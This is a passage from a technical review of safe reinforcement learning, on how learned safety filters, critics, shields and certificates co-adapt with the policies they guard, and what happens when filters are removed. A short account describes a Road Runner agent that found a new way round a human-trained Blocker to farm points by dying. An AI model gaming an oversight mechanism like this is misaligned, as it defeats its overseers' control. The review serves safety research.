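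Oversampling failures can also cause false alarms. Suppose the unsafe buffer holds 1,000 records and the safe buffer 99,000. One action appears in 10 unsafe records and 990 safe ones, so its risk is 1%. If half of each batch comes from each buffer, the action's unsafe records are drawn as often as its safe ones, because $10/1{,}000=990/99{,}000$, and the critic learns a risk of 50%. Giving each unsafe record 1/99 of the weight of a safe one corrects this. The receding-horizon paper argues that its two buffers help keep predictions calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match actual failure rates, but without such a correction they can make calibration worse.

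Some old records also become outdated as the policy changes. A record of a single executed action stays correct, and the program can use the current policy to compute new training targets from it. A label such as "failed within 25 steps", however, also depends on what the policy did in those steps. If a clumsy early policy fell from a certain posture, the label stays "unsafe" even after the policy has learned to recover. Intrinsic fear and the receding-horizon critic both use such labels, so keeping their old failures forever can preserve false alarms.

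Some researchers therefore prefer recent data. Srinivasan and colleagues report that their smaller buffer of recent runs seemed to give better risk estimates. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains language models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, discards the oldest failures once its buffer is full so that the examples match the current model. Gao and colleagues explain that MICE's memory holds only unsafe states from the previous version of the policy. Recent data reduce the problem of outdated labels but offer less protection against forgetting.

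### Putting the backup policy in control

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the effect of removing FAITH's other source of safety data, the episodes in which the backup actor controls the robot. Without these episodes, an average of 83.9% of runs were safe in the task with an object on a line, with a standard deviation of 27.9 percentage points across three training runs. Two perfectly safe agents and one that was safe in about 52% of its runs would produce this average and spread. The backup episodes may therefore help mainly by making an occasional very bad result less likely.

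These episodes give the critic much less evidence about the actions a task policy would choose. If all the data came from the backup policy, there would still be the gap described in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, where the safety policy never drags the bag. FAITH partly avoids this gap by also storing data from the task policy.

FAITH also trains its filter on randomly chosen proposals. This teaches the filter to correct actions the task policy rarely suggests, but the corrections are only as good as the critic's estimates, and the critic gets no data on the outcomes of actions the robot never executes.

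### A permanent table of mistakes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) replaces the network with a table. When an action proves catastrophic, the program permanently stores the state and action, and the shield blocks that action in that state. The agent cannot forget the mistake, and other agents can use the same table.

The test environment, LavaGrid, is a grid world with hidden lava that appears in different places. The agent receives a code for the current arrangement but cannot see the lava, so it learns nothing about one arrangement from a mistake in another. Only the agent with the table consistently learned the best route, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. One of them made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it hardly moved. Ten agents sharing a table learned the best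 route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

The paper states three limiting assumptions: the states and actions are discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns exactly which action was the mistake. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position, so an exact table would rarely block anything. The fatal action may also come many steps before the failure. If outcomes are partly random, a single failure can permanently ban a useful action. An action with a 1% risk of failure per attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

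To save memory, Shperberg and colleagues suggest removing mistakes that agents no longer encounter. That would bring back the original problem, since a policy that has stopped making a mistake may start again. They also suggest combining the table with a network that recognises similar dangers, but did not test this.

### Failures that only a better policy can reach

Failures collected before training can teach the critic about dangers without the agent having to fail first. In *Recovery RL*, such data accounted for most of the method's success in the block-pulling task. But Yang and colleagues point out that the method depends heavily on how well the offline data cover possible situations. In the Cart-Pole tests of *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, every mistake happened after the pretrained safety policy had taken over. The switch came too late, and the paper's analysis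 suggests that the safety policy had little training on those states and actions.

The hardest failures to cover in the critic's data are those an agent can cause only after it has learned some skill. A robot that cannot yet lift a carton cannot drop it from a height, so its buffer contains no such drops, however long it keeps old records. A backup policy that moves away from the carton will not produce any either, and a table of failures can list the drop only after it has happened. Someone preparing offline data could stage a drop, but only if they thought of it in advance.

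Saunders and colleagues encountered a late failure in the game *Road Runner*, in which the player has to escape from a coyote. They wanted the agent never to lose a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let it replay part of that level and score more points than it could on the next one. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

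The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame without any examples from later in training, so part of the problem was poor labelling rather than missing data. Relabelling could not have helped with places the agent had not yet reached. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, many rooms have deadly ledges. The researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of these rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

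## Policies that become unsafe when the filter is removed

Like the critic, the task policy gets no experience of the actions a filter blocks. If the filter turns every rough pull on the carton into a gentle one, proposing a rough pull doesn't reduce the task policy's reward. The robot handles cartons safely with the filter on, but the task policy may not have learned to do so by itself, and cartons may start to fall once the filter is off.

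### What a corrected action fails to teach

In the A-and-B example, action aliasing gives a task policy trained behind a perfect filter no reason to prefer creeping to rushing at B, so it might end up proposing each half the time. If the filter were then removed, the policy would rush on half of its visits to B and fail on a quarter of them. An agent trained without a filter would fail several times at first, but it would learn to creep if failures reduced its reward enough.

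Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy should not learn to rely on a supervisor who is present only during training. Q-learning on executed actions may not prevent this, even though it ignores the filter. If the filter blocks every rush at B, the network may never get the data to correct its estimate of the value of rushing.

A filter also keeps the robot out of states close to failure, so the task policy gets no practice in them. Without the filter, one small mistake can take the robot into a state from which the policy has never learned to recover.

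Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, show both effects in simulated teams of robots that cross an arena with obstacles. The researchers trained three robots with soft actor-critic while a filter corrected their actions based on their positions and equations of motion. When the filter was removed after training, the robots still reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

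The researchers also tried implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions in the replay buffer, where the corrected actions were stored. Collisions fell to 8.0%, so most of the earlier collisions probably came from overvaluing proposed actions that the filter used to correct. But when the same policies controlled teams of 16 without further training, every episode had a collision. The filtered data contained no near-collisions in crowded conditions for the policies to learn from.

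To fill this gap, the program generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's correction for each, and trains the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter such a state. With this addition, implicit Q-learning had no collisions in 300 episodes with three robots, and collided in 7.0% of episodes with 16. The method depends on the filter's corrections being right in states no robot has visited. A filter computed from a model can be correct there, but a learned critic has no data on those states, and the policy would copy its mistakes.

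Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for policies that copy the filter imperfectly. Their filter lets a robot approach an obstacle at a speed of at most $\alpha h$, where $h$ is the distance left before it enters a safety margin. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this speed by more than $\nu$, the robot goes no further than $\nu/\alpha$ into the margin. With $\alpha=2$ per second and an excess of at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot enters the margin by at most 5 centimetres. The errors do not add up over time, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer. This simple bound assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly, which the robots in the experiment above could not do.

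### Taking the shield away in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) tests whether agents can learn safe behaviour behind a shield in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield uses a model of the game to compute each corridor's risk of a collision within the next 15 steps, and blocks corridors that are too risky. Because the shield relies on this model instead of a learned critic, the experiment separates the effect of relying on a shield from the effect of critic errors.

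One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that blocked actions with a risk above 1%. Two more trained with an "informed" shield, which also deducted 100 points for each blocked action. One of these had a threshold of 1% and the other 50%. Agents gained 100 points for winning a game and lost 100 for losing. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield. The table shows the results for a reward that encouraged risky attacks.

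| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 39.1 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 60.3 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 45.1 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one won 94 more games than the best of the others. It also collided less often in unshielded tests during training. Penalizing blocked actions helped the shielded agents, but they still did worse than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent has trouble learning from a penalty for an action that might cause a collision several steps later. The penalty is also the same for a corridor with a 2% risk of a crash as for a certain crash, so the agent cannot learn from it which is worse.

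With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, and chance could explain the differences. The shield prevented many losses during training, but training with it gave the finished agent no clear advantage, even when the shield stayed on.

### Penalties for interventions

A penalty worked much better in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), where a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The filter limited its approach speed by the same $\alpha h$ rule. A robot trained with the filter alone succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A robot trained and tested without one succeeded in 51.4%. With a penalty added to the filtered training, the robot succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter and 92.7% without it.

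The penalty grows with both the excess speed and the size of the correction. If the robot may approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second and the policy proposes 1.5, the penalty is about 113 points. The robot loses only 1 point for a collision and can gain up to 20 for a step towards the goal. The robot trained without a filter or penalty therefore had little direct incentive to avoid collisions, which makes its 51.4% success rate a weak baseline. A robot trained with the penalty but no filter succeeded in 91.9% of tests, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered behaviour, while the filter prevented violations during training.

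This success did not carry over to crowded scenes. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three robots among four obstacles, the unfiltered robots collided in 44% of episodes and reached only 11% of their goals. They explain that every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something, which the penalty discourages.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight of a penalty on squared corrections for a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The table gives average returns over five training runs, out of a maximum of 250.

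| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that gave the best return with the filter on gave a very poor policy without it. A weight of 10 eliminated the difference in average return, but returns varied more than three times as much without the filter. Every agent still violated its limits once the filter was off, although larger penalties made violations less frequent. The drone could earn a high return while violating its limits because the path extended slightly beyond the permitted area and the drone earned reward for following it there.

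Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most extensive removal experiment, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, using four types of filter or none and several ways of penalising interventions and recording corrected actions. They tested every agent with and without its filter, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will depend on it.

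### Gradual withdrawal

An agent can stop relying on a shield if it keeps learning as the shield is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only part of their surroundings in six grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without running into patrolling robots. The shield, again computed from a model, removed unsafe actions from the agent's choices.

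In two of the training schedules, the shield was always on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. One schedule then switched it off at once, and the other applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, counting at most one per episode, averaged over the six environments.

| Schedule | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
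|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

If the filter is removed gradually, the policy can learn from occasional failures to stop making unsafe proposals before the filter is gone. For example, if a filter at B steps in 90% of the time, a proposed rush leads to failure 5% of the time instead of 50%. The low number of violations during learning is partly due to the shield's continued protection, but the agents also had very few violations afterwards.

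Even when the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations after learning as agents trained without one, the opposite of the result in *Snake*. One likely reason is that the *Snake* agents could not learn from their mistakes after losing the shield, whereas these agents trained for another 4,000 episodes. The shield also helped them find rare rewards. In one environment, an agent that moved at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, but after its sudden removal, violations occurred in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes (1,867 violations) as the agents relearned.

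### The case for leaving the filter on

If the agent will always have the same reliable filter, it doesn't matter that its task policy would be unsafe alone. The separation theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes this arrangement, and Zhang and colleagues also deploy FAITH's task policy together with its learned filter. If the filter will never be removed, penalising corrections can lower performance for no benefit. In the drone experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the filtered return by 5%.

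Training with the filter can also make the policy better at its task. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu and colleagues kept their four-legged robots' frozen filters on during both training and matches. In the game with identical roles, these robots won 76.5% of their matches and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter to four kinds of robot that had trained without it raised their share of safe matches by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7 points and left them far below 76.5%. These robots had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it interrupted.

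Adding a filter that the robots had not trained with had a worse effect in a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended. Robots whose training episodes had ended at the first violation won 68.1% of matches without the filter and 46.0% with it, and the filter did not make them safer. Wu and colleagues did not report how robots trained with the filter performed without it, so the study supports training with the filter but does not measure how much the policies relied on it.

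*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of training and flying with or without a safety layer. The simulated drone learned to fly through mazes by imitating an expert controller, not by reinforcement learning. The layer uses a map to find a safe range of accelerations and moves each proposed acceleration into that range in ten fixed calculation steps. The table gives the number of flights, out of 108, that reached the goal.

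| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

No drone touched a wall with the layer on. With the smallest dataset, 102 flights reached the goal when the researchers trained the policy with the layer, compared with 60 when they added it after training. In one of the failures, the layer reduced the drone's acceleration to zero at a bend. The drone stopped, its view did not change, and it kept proposing the same acceleration. The policy trained with the layer proposed a different sideways movement, which left it some forward acceleration after the correction.

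Training with the layer gave better results than adding it afterwards on the smallest dataset and slightly worse results on the two larger ones, but the first difference is much better supported. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, the number of starting positions in each maze. This suggests that a policy usually either succeeded from all six or failed from all six, so the comparison rests on 18 combinations of maze and training run. On the smallest dataset, policies trained with the layer succeeded in the equivalent of 17 combinations, compared with 10 when the layer was added afterwards. On the larger datasets, they succeeded in 15 and 16, compared with 17 each time.

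The policies trained with the layer relied on it. At every dataset size, fewer of their flights reached the goal with the layer off. Most of the failed flights ran out of time and only six hit a wall, so reliance can reduce performance without causing many accidents.

### When the filter is learned, changes or meets new conditions

A learned filter misses some dangers, and a policy that relies on it gives it more dangers to miss. If the policy proposes an unsafe action at a share $u$ of steps and the filter misses a share $m$ of these, the robot executes an unsafe action at a share

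$$u\,m$$

of steps. Suppose the filter misses 2% of unsafe proposals. A policy that makes such proposals at 1% of steps has a 2% chance of executing at least one in 100 steps, if the errors are independent. For a reliant policy that makes them at 40% of steps, the chance is 55%. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but the careful policy provides a second layer of protection. Joint training can make the difference larger, because the policy may learn to favour the unsafe actions that the filter misses.

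An update that makes the filter more permissive has the same effect as removing it for the actions it newly allows. A policy can adapt to the change only if it is still learning, and then only after some failures. The results of Carr and colleagues suggest that gradual changes cause fewer of these failures than sudden ones. A new critic that is more accurate on average can still be more dangerous for a particular policy if it misses an unsafe action that the policy often proposes, so the critic and policy would need to be tested together after every update. A stricter update is less likely to cause accidents, but it can reduce performance, as the unfamiliar filter did in the attack-and-defence game.

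A filter can become less effective in new conditions even if the filter itself stays the same. In the USB task, Shithil and Liu's critic missed more than twice as large a share of unsafe runs when they changed the area around the port. Wu and colleagues tested their robot against a human who used tactics that were not in its training. The robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These results are encouraging, but there were too few trials for a precise estimate.

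*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but without any guarantee. The task policy's behaviour is also unpredictable on unfamiliar inputs, so both can fail at once. The paper investigates adjusting the filter's caution according to how much the task policy can be trusted on the current input. This could make the filter too lenient with a policy that has come to rely on it, if the measure of trust depends mainly on how familiar the input is. Such a policy may have visited a state thousands of times and proposed an unsafe action each time, which the filter corrected.

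## Training schedules that limit co-adaptation

The policy and the filter co-adapt because updates to each affect what the other learns. A training schedule controls when each is updated, so it can weaken or remove either one's influence on the other.

### Freezing and warm-up

Freezing the filter before the task begins, as SEVI and TU-Recovery do, gives the policy one fixed environment to learn in. But the policy can still drift towards dangers that the filter misses, and the filter no longer learns from failures. In the A-and-B example, a filter that wrongly allows rushing may start to block it after one failure if the filter is still learning. A frozen filter keeps allowing it, so an agent that always rushes fails on half of its visits to B.

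A warm-up lets the critic learn before the filter starts to intervene, so that an untrained critic cannot block safe actions at random. In the SafeRL-Kit driving experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a warm-up for both the safety layer and their version of *Recovery RL*. They set the warm-up ratio to 0.2, which would be 100,000 of the 500,000 steps in the speed-limit task. After the warm-up, the filter and the policy influence each other.

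The agent has no protection during a warm-up. In the speed-limit task, a car trained only for reward broke the limit at almost every step. If the cars did the same during the warm-up, the warm-up alone would produce a violation rate of about 20% over the whole run. The reported rates were 33% with the safety layer and 43% with *Recovery RL*, although the paper's text mentions only about 10%. The *Recovery RL* car averaged 187 violations per episode of up to 500 steps, so the warm-up probably doesn't explain all of them. The researchers did not test the same agents without a warm-up, so its benefit is unknown.

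A warm-up can be much shorter for a critic that estimates reward. The warm-up in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) took 0.5% of the training steps, and letting the new critic guide the policy during it generally improved later results. Using an untrained safety critic that early is riskier, because some of its false alarms may become permanent.

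### Taking turns and moving slowly

With alternating updates, as in FAITH and the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, each component has a fixed target during its turn, but the target still moves between turns. If the correct values move by up to $d$ and the critic then makes $m$ updates, its largest error can settle as high as

$$\frac{d}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.01$, this limit is 0.1 for one update per turn and about 0.015 for ten. The formula assumes that every update covers all states and actions, so it does not apply to actions that the filter has always blocked.

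Another approach limits how far the policy can move in one update. Suppose the filter mistakenly starts to allow rushing at B, and the agent visits B 100 times between updates. A policy that switches to rushing every time will fail about 50 times before the critic can adjust. If an update can raise the share of rushes by only one percentage point, the agent rushes about once and has roughly an even chance of failing. This gives the critic time to learn from the first few failures, but if it doesn't, the policy can still reach the same dangerous behaviour after 100 updates.

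In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged robot's policy in simulation, then adapt it to a second simulator or the real world. They restrict the policy's updates during adaptation by freezing the original network weights and training only a low-rank correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a rank-1 correction has 512 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. A separately trained recovery policy takes over if the robot is about to tilt too far.

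The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls, over four training runs.

| Fine-tuning method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

The paper's text gives 27 failures for full fine-tuning with a filter on the jumping task, but its table gives 17.5. The text also differs from the table in reporting no failures for SLowRL. The abstract describes SLowRL's violations as near zero, which fits the table better. SLowRL had far fewer failures than full fine-tuning with the same filter in both sets of numbers.

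This is evidence that restricting the policy can help, but it does not test joint training, because the filter stayed fixed during adaptation. A low rank limits the kinds of changes an update can make, but not how large they are. Daneshmand and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SLowRL than for full fine-tuning. They did not test low-rank updates without the filter, so it is unclear how safe these updates would be alone.

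### CRABS: a new certificate for each policy

A more demanding schedule rechecks the filter for every new policy. If this is done with test episodes, 300 episodes without a failure give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Repeating the test for 1,000 policy updates would take 300,000 episodes in a setting where failures do no harm.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, search for failures in a learned model instead. Their method, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), uses a function $h(s)$ called a barrier certificate, which has to meet three conditions:

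1. It is zero or positive in the starting state.
2. It is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If it is zero or positive in some state, it is still zero or positive after the policy's next action.

An agent that starts in the region where $h\ge 0$ therefore never leaves it, and the region contains no unsafe states. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track, and the certificate's region extends 0.8 metres to either side. A policy that halves the cart's distance from the centre at every step keeps it inside the region. A policy that increases the distance by 10% can move the cart from 0.8 to 0.88 metres, outside the region, so the certificate is invalid for that policy.

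CRABS builds the first two conditions into the formula

$$h(s)=1-\ln\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s),$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $s_0$ is the starting state. The designer writes $B$ so that it is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever the network learns, $h$ is about $1-\ln 2\approx 0.31$ at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Training only has to establish the third condition.

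The algorithm starts with a safe policy that earns little reward, then repeats four steps:

1. **Collect data.** The agent draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and looks for one that should keep it inside the region. If there is none, it takes the policy's own action without noise.
2. **Update the model.** Five neural networks learn from the data to predict the next state.
3. **Update the certificate.** The program keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards places where the policy would leave the region. It then changes $h$ to remove these violations. An extra term discourages the new region from losing parts of the old one.
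4. **Update the policy.** The policy learns to earn more reward, while the same kind of search finds states in which it would leave the region and trains it to stay inside.

In the third step, the region has to contain all five predictions. If the cart is at 0.8 metres and four networks predict 0.75 but one predicts 0.82, the condition fails. This check works if the model is calibrated, meaning the true next state always lies within the predicted range. But five networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and the search can miss a violation. Luo and Ma describe their ensemble as a heuristic and do not claim a complete safety guarantee.

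CRABS was tested on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, whose states have only two to four numbers. In three of the tasks, the agent earns the most reward close to the safety limit. CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs per task. The competing methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe episodes even in a simple pendulum task. They included Recovery RL and SQRL, which also received 40,000 steps of earlier data. Ordinary soft actor-critic earned the most reward in the two cart tasks.

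The count of zero violations covers only the CRABS phase. Luo and Ma obtained the safe starting policy by running soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps and picking the first safe version, and they did not count violations during that run. For the two cart tasks, they also trained the first model on 500 safe episodes. The method is also slow, taking about 60 hours for one run of the hardest task, including 33 hours for the certificate. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate model when states had more dimensions, so the result may not extend to complex robots.

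### Learning the certificate and the policy together

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains the risk of learning a certificate without the policy. Some earlier methods trained a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones and then looked for a policy. Such a classifier contains no information about where the policy will go next. In the cart example, both policies have the same safe and unsafe positions, but only one policy stays inside the safe region.

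Jin and colleagues therefore train both together, but their practical training loss averages the third condition over sampled states. If the policy breaks the condition by 1 in one state and meets it with 0.2 to spare in ten others, the average is about −0.09, so the loss for this condition is zero despite the violation. They acknowledge that the average is a weaker check than the worst case. CRABS searches for states like the violating one in this example, which an average can miss.

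Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, do without a model of the environment. Their certificate is a danger score with three adjustable numbers, $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$:

$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d .$$

Here $d$ is the distance to an obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance, and $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes. A positive score means danger. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, has to stay at least 0.3 metres away, and approaches at 2 metres per second. Based on distance alone, the score is $d_{\min}-d=-0.2$, which counts as safe, although the robot may be unable to brake in time. With $\sigma=0$, $n=1$ and $k=0.5$, the score is $-0.2+1=0.8$, and the robot has to slow down.

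A certificate of this kind is valid if every state has some action that lowers a positive score or keeps a low score from becoming positive. Its validity does not depend on the current policy, unlike that of a CRABS certificate. But the algorithm can test the certificate only on the actions the current policy takes. If the score rises when it should fall, either no action could have lowered it or the policy has not learned the right action yet. The policy learns fastest and the certificate slowest, to give the policy time to find a suitable action before the certificate changes.

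Ma and colleagues prove that this process converges to a local optimum, assuming among other things that the critic is fully trained at each stage. The certificate constrains the policy's training but never blocks an action, so the agent can still fail while it learns. In simulated navigation tasks, only their method produced final policies with no violations in any task.

They also ran the same learning algorithm with fixed certificates. The policy kept breaking the condition on the score after training had converged when the score used only distance or was hand-tuned. It reached almost zero violations with a fixed certificate that earlier research had verified, as it did with the learned certificate. In these tasks, updating the certificate helped when the original was faulty but had no clear safety advantage over a good fixed one.

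### What JointSAC trains

JointSAC, by Rao and colleagues, has no separate task policy and no filter that checks its actions. It trains a single policy together with an adversary that disturbs the robot, and uses two kinds of critic. The safety critic estimates how safe the current policy is. The joint critic estimates reward but caps it with the safety estimate. Without the adversary, its equation is

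$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\},$$

where $g$ measures the present safety margin and is negative in unsafe states. The researchers multiply the margin by a large number $K$ so that the cap rarely affects safe actions.

Suppose a robot can choose between three routes, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that the first term hardly matters.

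| Route | Task value | Safety value before scaling | Joint value, $K=100$ | Joint value, $K=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 60 | −0.1 | −10 | −100 |
| Safe, close to an obstacle | 50 | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe, far from obstacles | 40 | 0.3 | 30 | 40 |

The robot avoids the unsafe route either way, but it finds the better of the two safe routes only with the larger $K$. Rao and colleagues warn that a very large $K$ can make training numerically unstable.

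In JointSAC, the safety critic learns fast and the joint critic slowly, the opposite of the order in *Joint Synthesis*. The methods need different orders because their safety components measure different things. JointSAC's safety critic has to fit the current policy before that policy changes, while the certificate in *Joint Synthesis* has to change slowly enough for the policy to learn to make the best possible use of it.

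The researchers prove that, with finitely many states and actions, learning converges to the best safe policy if it first gets close to a safe solution and the safety critic correctly rejects unsafe actions there. The proof therefore explains why learning would stay safe and improve from that point, but not how an untrained agent reaches it. The neural-network version has no such guarantee.

In tests with adversarial disturbances, JointSAC's finished policies had average costs of at most 0.03 in all 11 environments. Each average covers 300 test episodes for each of five training runs. A conventional safety filter's average cost rounded to 0.00 in seven environments but reached 0.35 in one of the others. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter in ten of the 11 environments. The cost averages exclude failures during training, when JointSAC has no veto to prevent them.

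### Frozen filters and unfamiliar policies

Few experiments change only whether the filter keeps learning. The closest is the block-pulling ablation in *Recovery RL*, where performance fell only moderately when the pretrained filter stopped learning. The fixed certificates in *Joint Synthesis* also allow a fair comparison, although they constrain training rather than veto actions. Luo and Ma tested CRABS with a fixed, hand-written certificate, and the agent earned little reward and committed many violations. This test cannot isolate the effect of freezing, because the certificate also came from a different source.

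Related experiments suggest that a critic can become outdated when the robot moves to a new environment. When Daneshmand and colleagues froze the critic that estimates reward, its final training loss was 0.2 instead of 0.007, and the robot failed to learn a good gait. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) describes aligning pretrained reward and cost critics with a pretrained policy before further training. Aligning only the cost critic led to very poor results, and aligning only the reward critic made training unstable. Neither experiment included a safety critic that could veto actions.

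A filter that works with unfamiliar policies depends less on the policy it trained with. FAITH's trained filter worked well with a new task policy in two small tasks, but Wu and colleagues' filters sometimes made results worse for robots that had not trained with them.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a filter on three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter was not trained with any of them. It used an exact copy of the simulator to predict the outcome of each movement the model proposed. If the movement was unsafe, the filter compared 15 alternatives from the same model and, if necessary, two simple fallback movements. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the LIBERO benchmarks, which simulate object-handling tasks, and on a harder variant of them.

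This shows that an exact filter can work with several policies, but learned critics were much worse at choosing between movements. Bolla trained them on 46,202 decisions from one policy. Given a dangerous case and a safe one from anywhere in the test data, the best critics assigned the dangerous case the higher risk about 86% of the time. One of these critics received only the state, not the proposed movement, so this score mainly measures how well a critic detects dangerous situations. The critics that received the movement correctly ranked safe and unsafe options in the same state only 55–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

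If a schedule checks its critic only for overall accuracy, a critic that can barely identify which action to block could pass. Few of the training decisions could help the critic learn this, since only 1,641 had both safe and unsafe options. The exact filter is also too slow for real use on the hardware tested, because it took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the proposed movement was unsafe, while the robot carried out each decision in a quarter of a second.

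### Language-model and vision-language-action agents

There is little published work on jointly training a language-model or vision-language-action agent and a critic that can veto its actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives constrained training, reward shaping and the removal of unwanted behaviour as examples of safety methods that change the policy itself, but none of these is a jointly trained veto.

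*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a safety critic alongside a vision-language-action model and keeps updating the critic so that it stays accurate as the model's behaviour changes. The critic only controls how the model learns, and the finished model runs without a filter. During training, if the critic rates the model's action as safe, the update uses reward alone. Otherwise, the update moves the action towards a higher safety value.

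In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's success rate averaged 13 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises expected cost. Safety costs fell by 21% to 74%, an average of about 47%, although the paper's abstract gives 57%. If a danger goes undetected, the policy learns from reward alone in a situation where it needs a safety correction. Tayal and Nambi also point out that the critic can learn the boundary of the safe region only where the policy goes.

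Work on language-model agents often uses "coevolution" for a pair of components other than the agent and its guard. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard learns from an agent's tool calls while a growing archive supplies new attack strategies. The guard also keeps training on saved examples, which may reduce forgetting. To isolate the benefit of new attacks, a control experiment trains the guard in the same way but keeps the archive fixed. *AgentPolicyForge* updates the guard and the archive but not the task agent, so it does not test how the agent adapts to its guard.

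*SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a guard that adapts alongside a safety harness, which accumulates safety knowledge while the agent runs. The harness still improved safety when the researchers replaced the guard with a different, fixed one. This suggests that the harness did not depend on its original guard, but the experiment did not test whether a learned veto works with an unfamiliar task policy.

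### Comparing the schedules

| Schedule | Protection | Remaining failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the filter | The policy learns in a fixed environment | Failures do not correct missed dangers or false alarms | A good fixed certificate matched a learned one in the tests of Ma and colleagues |
| Warm up the critic | An untrained critic cannot block safe actions | The agent has no protection at first, and co-adaptation can start later | Zhang and colleagues used it for driving but did not test its effect |
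| Alternate updates | Each component has a fixed target during its turn | The target moves between turns | Several methods include it, but there is little evidence on its separate effect |
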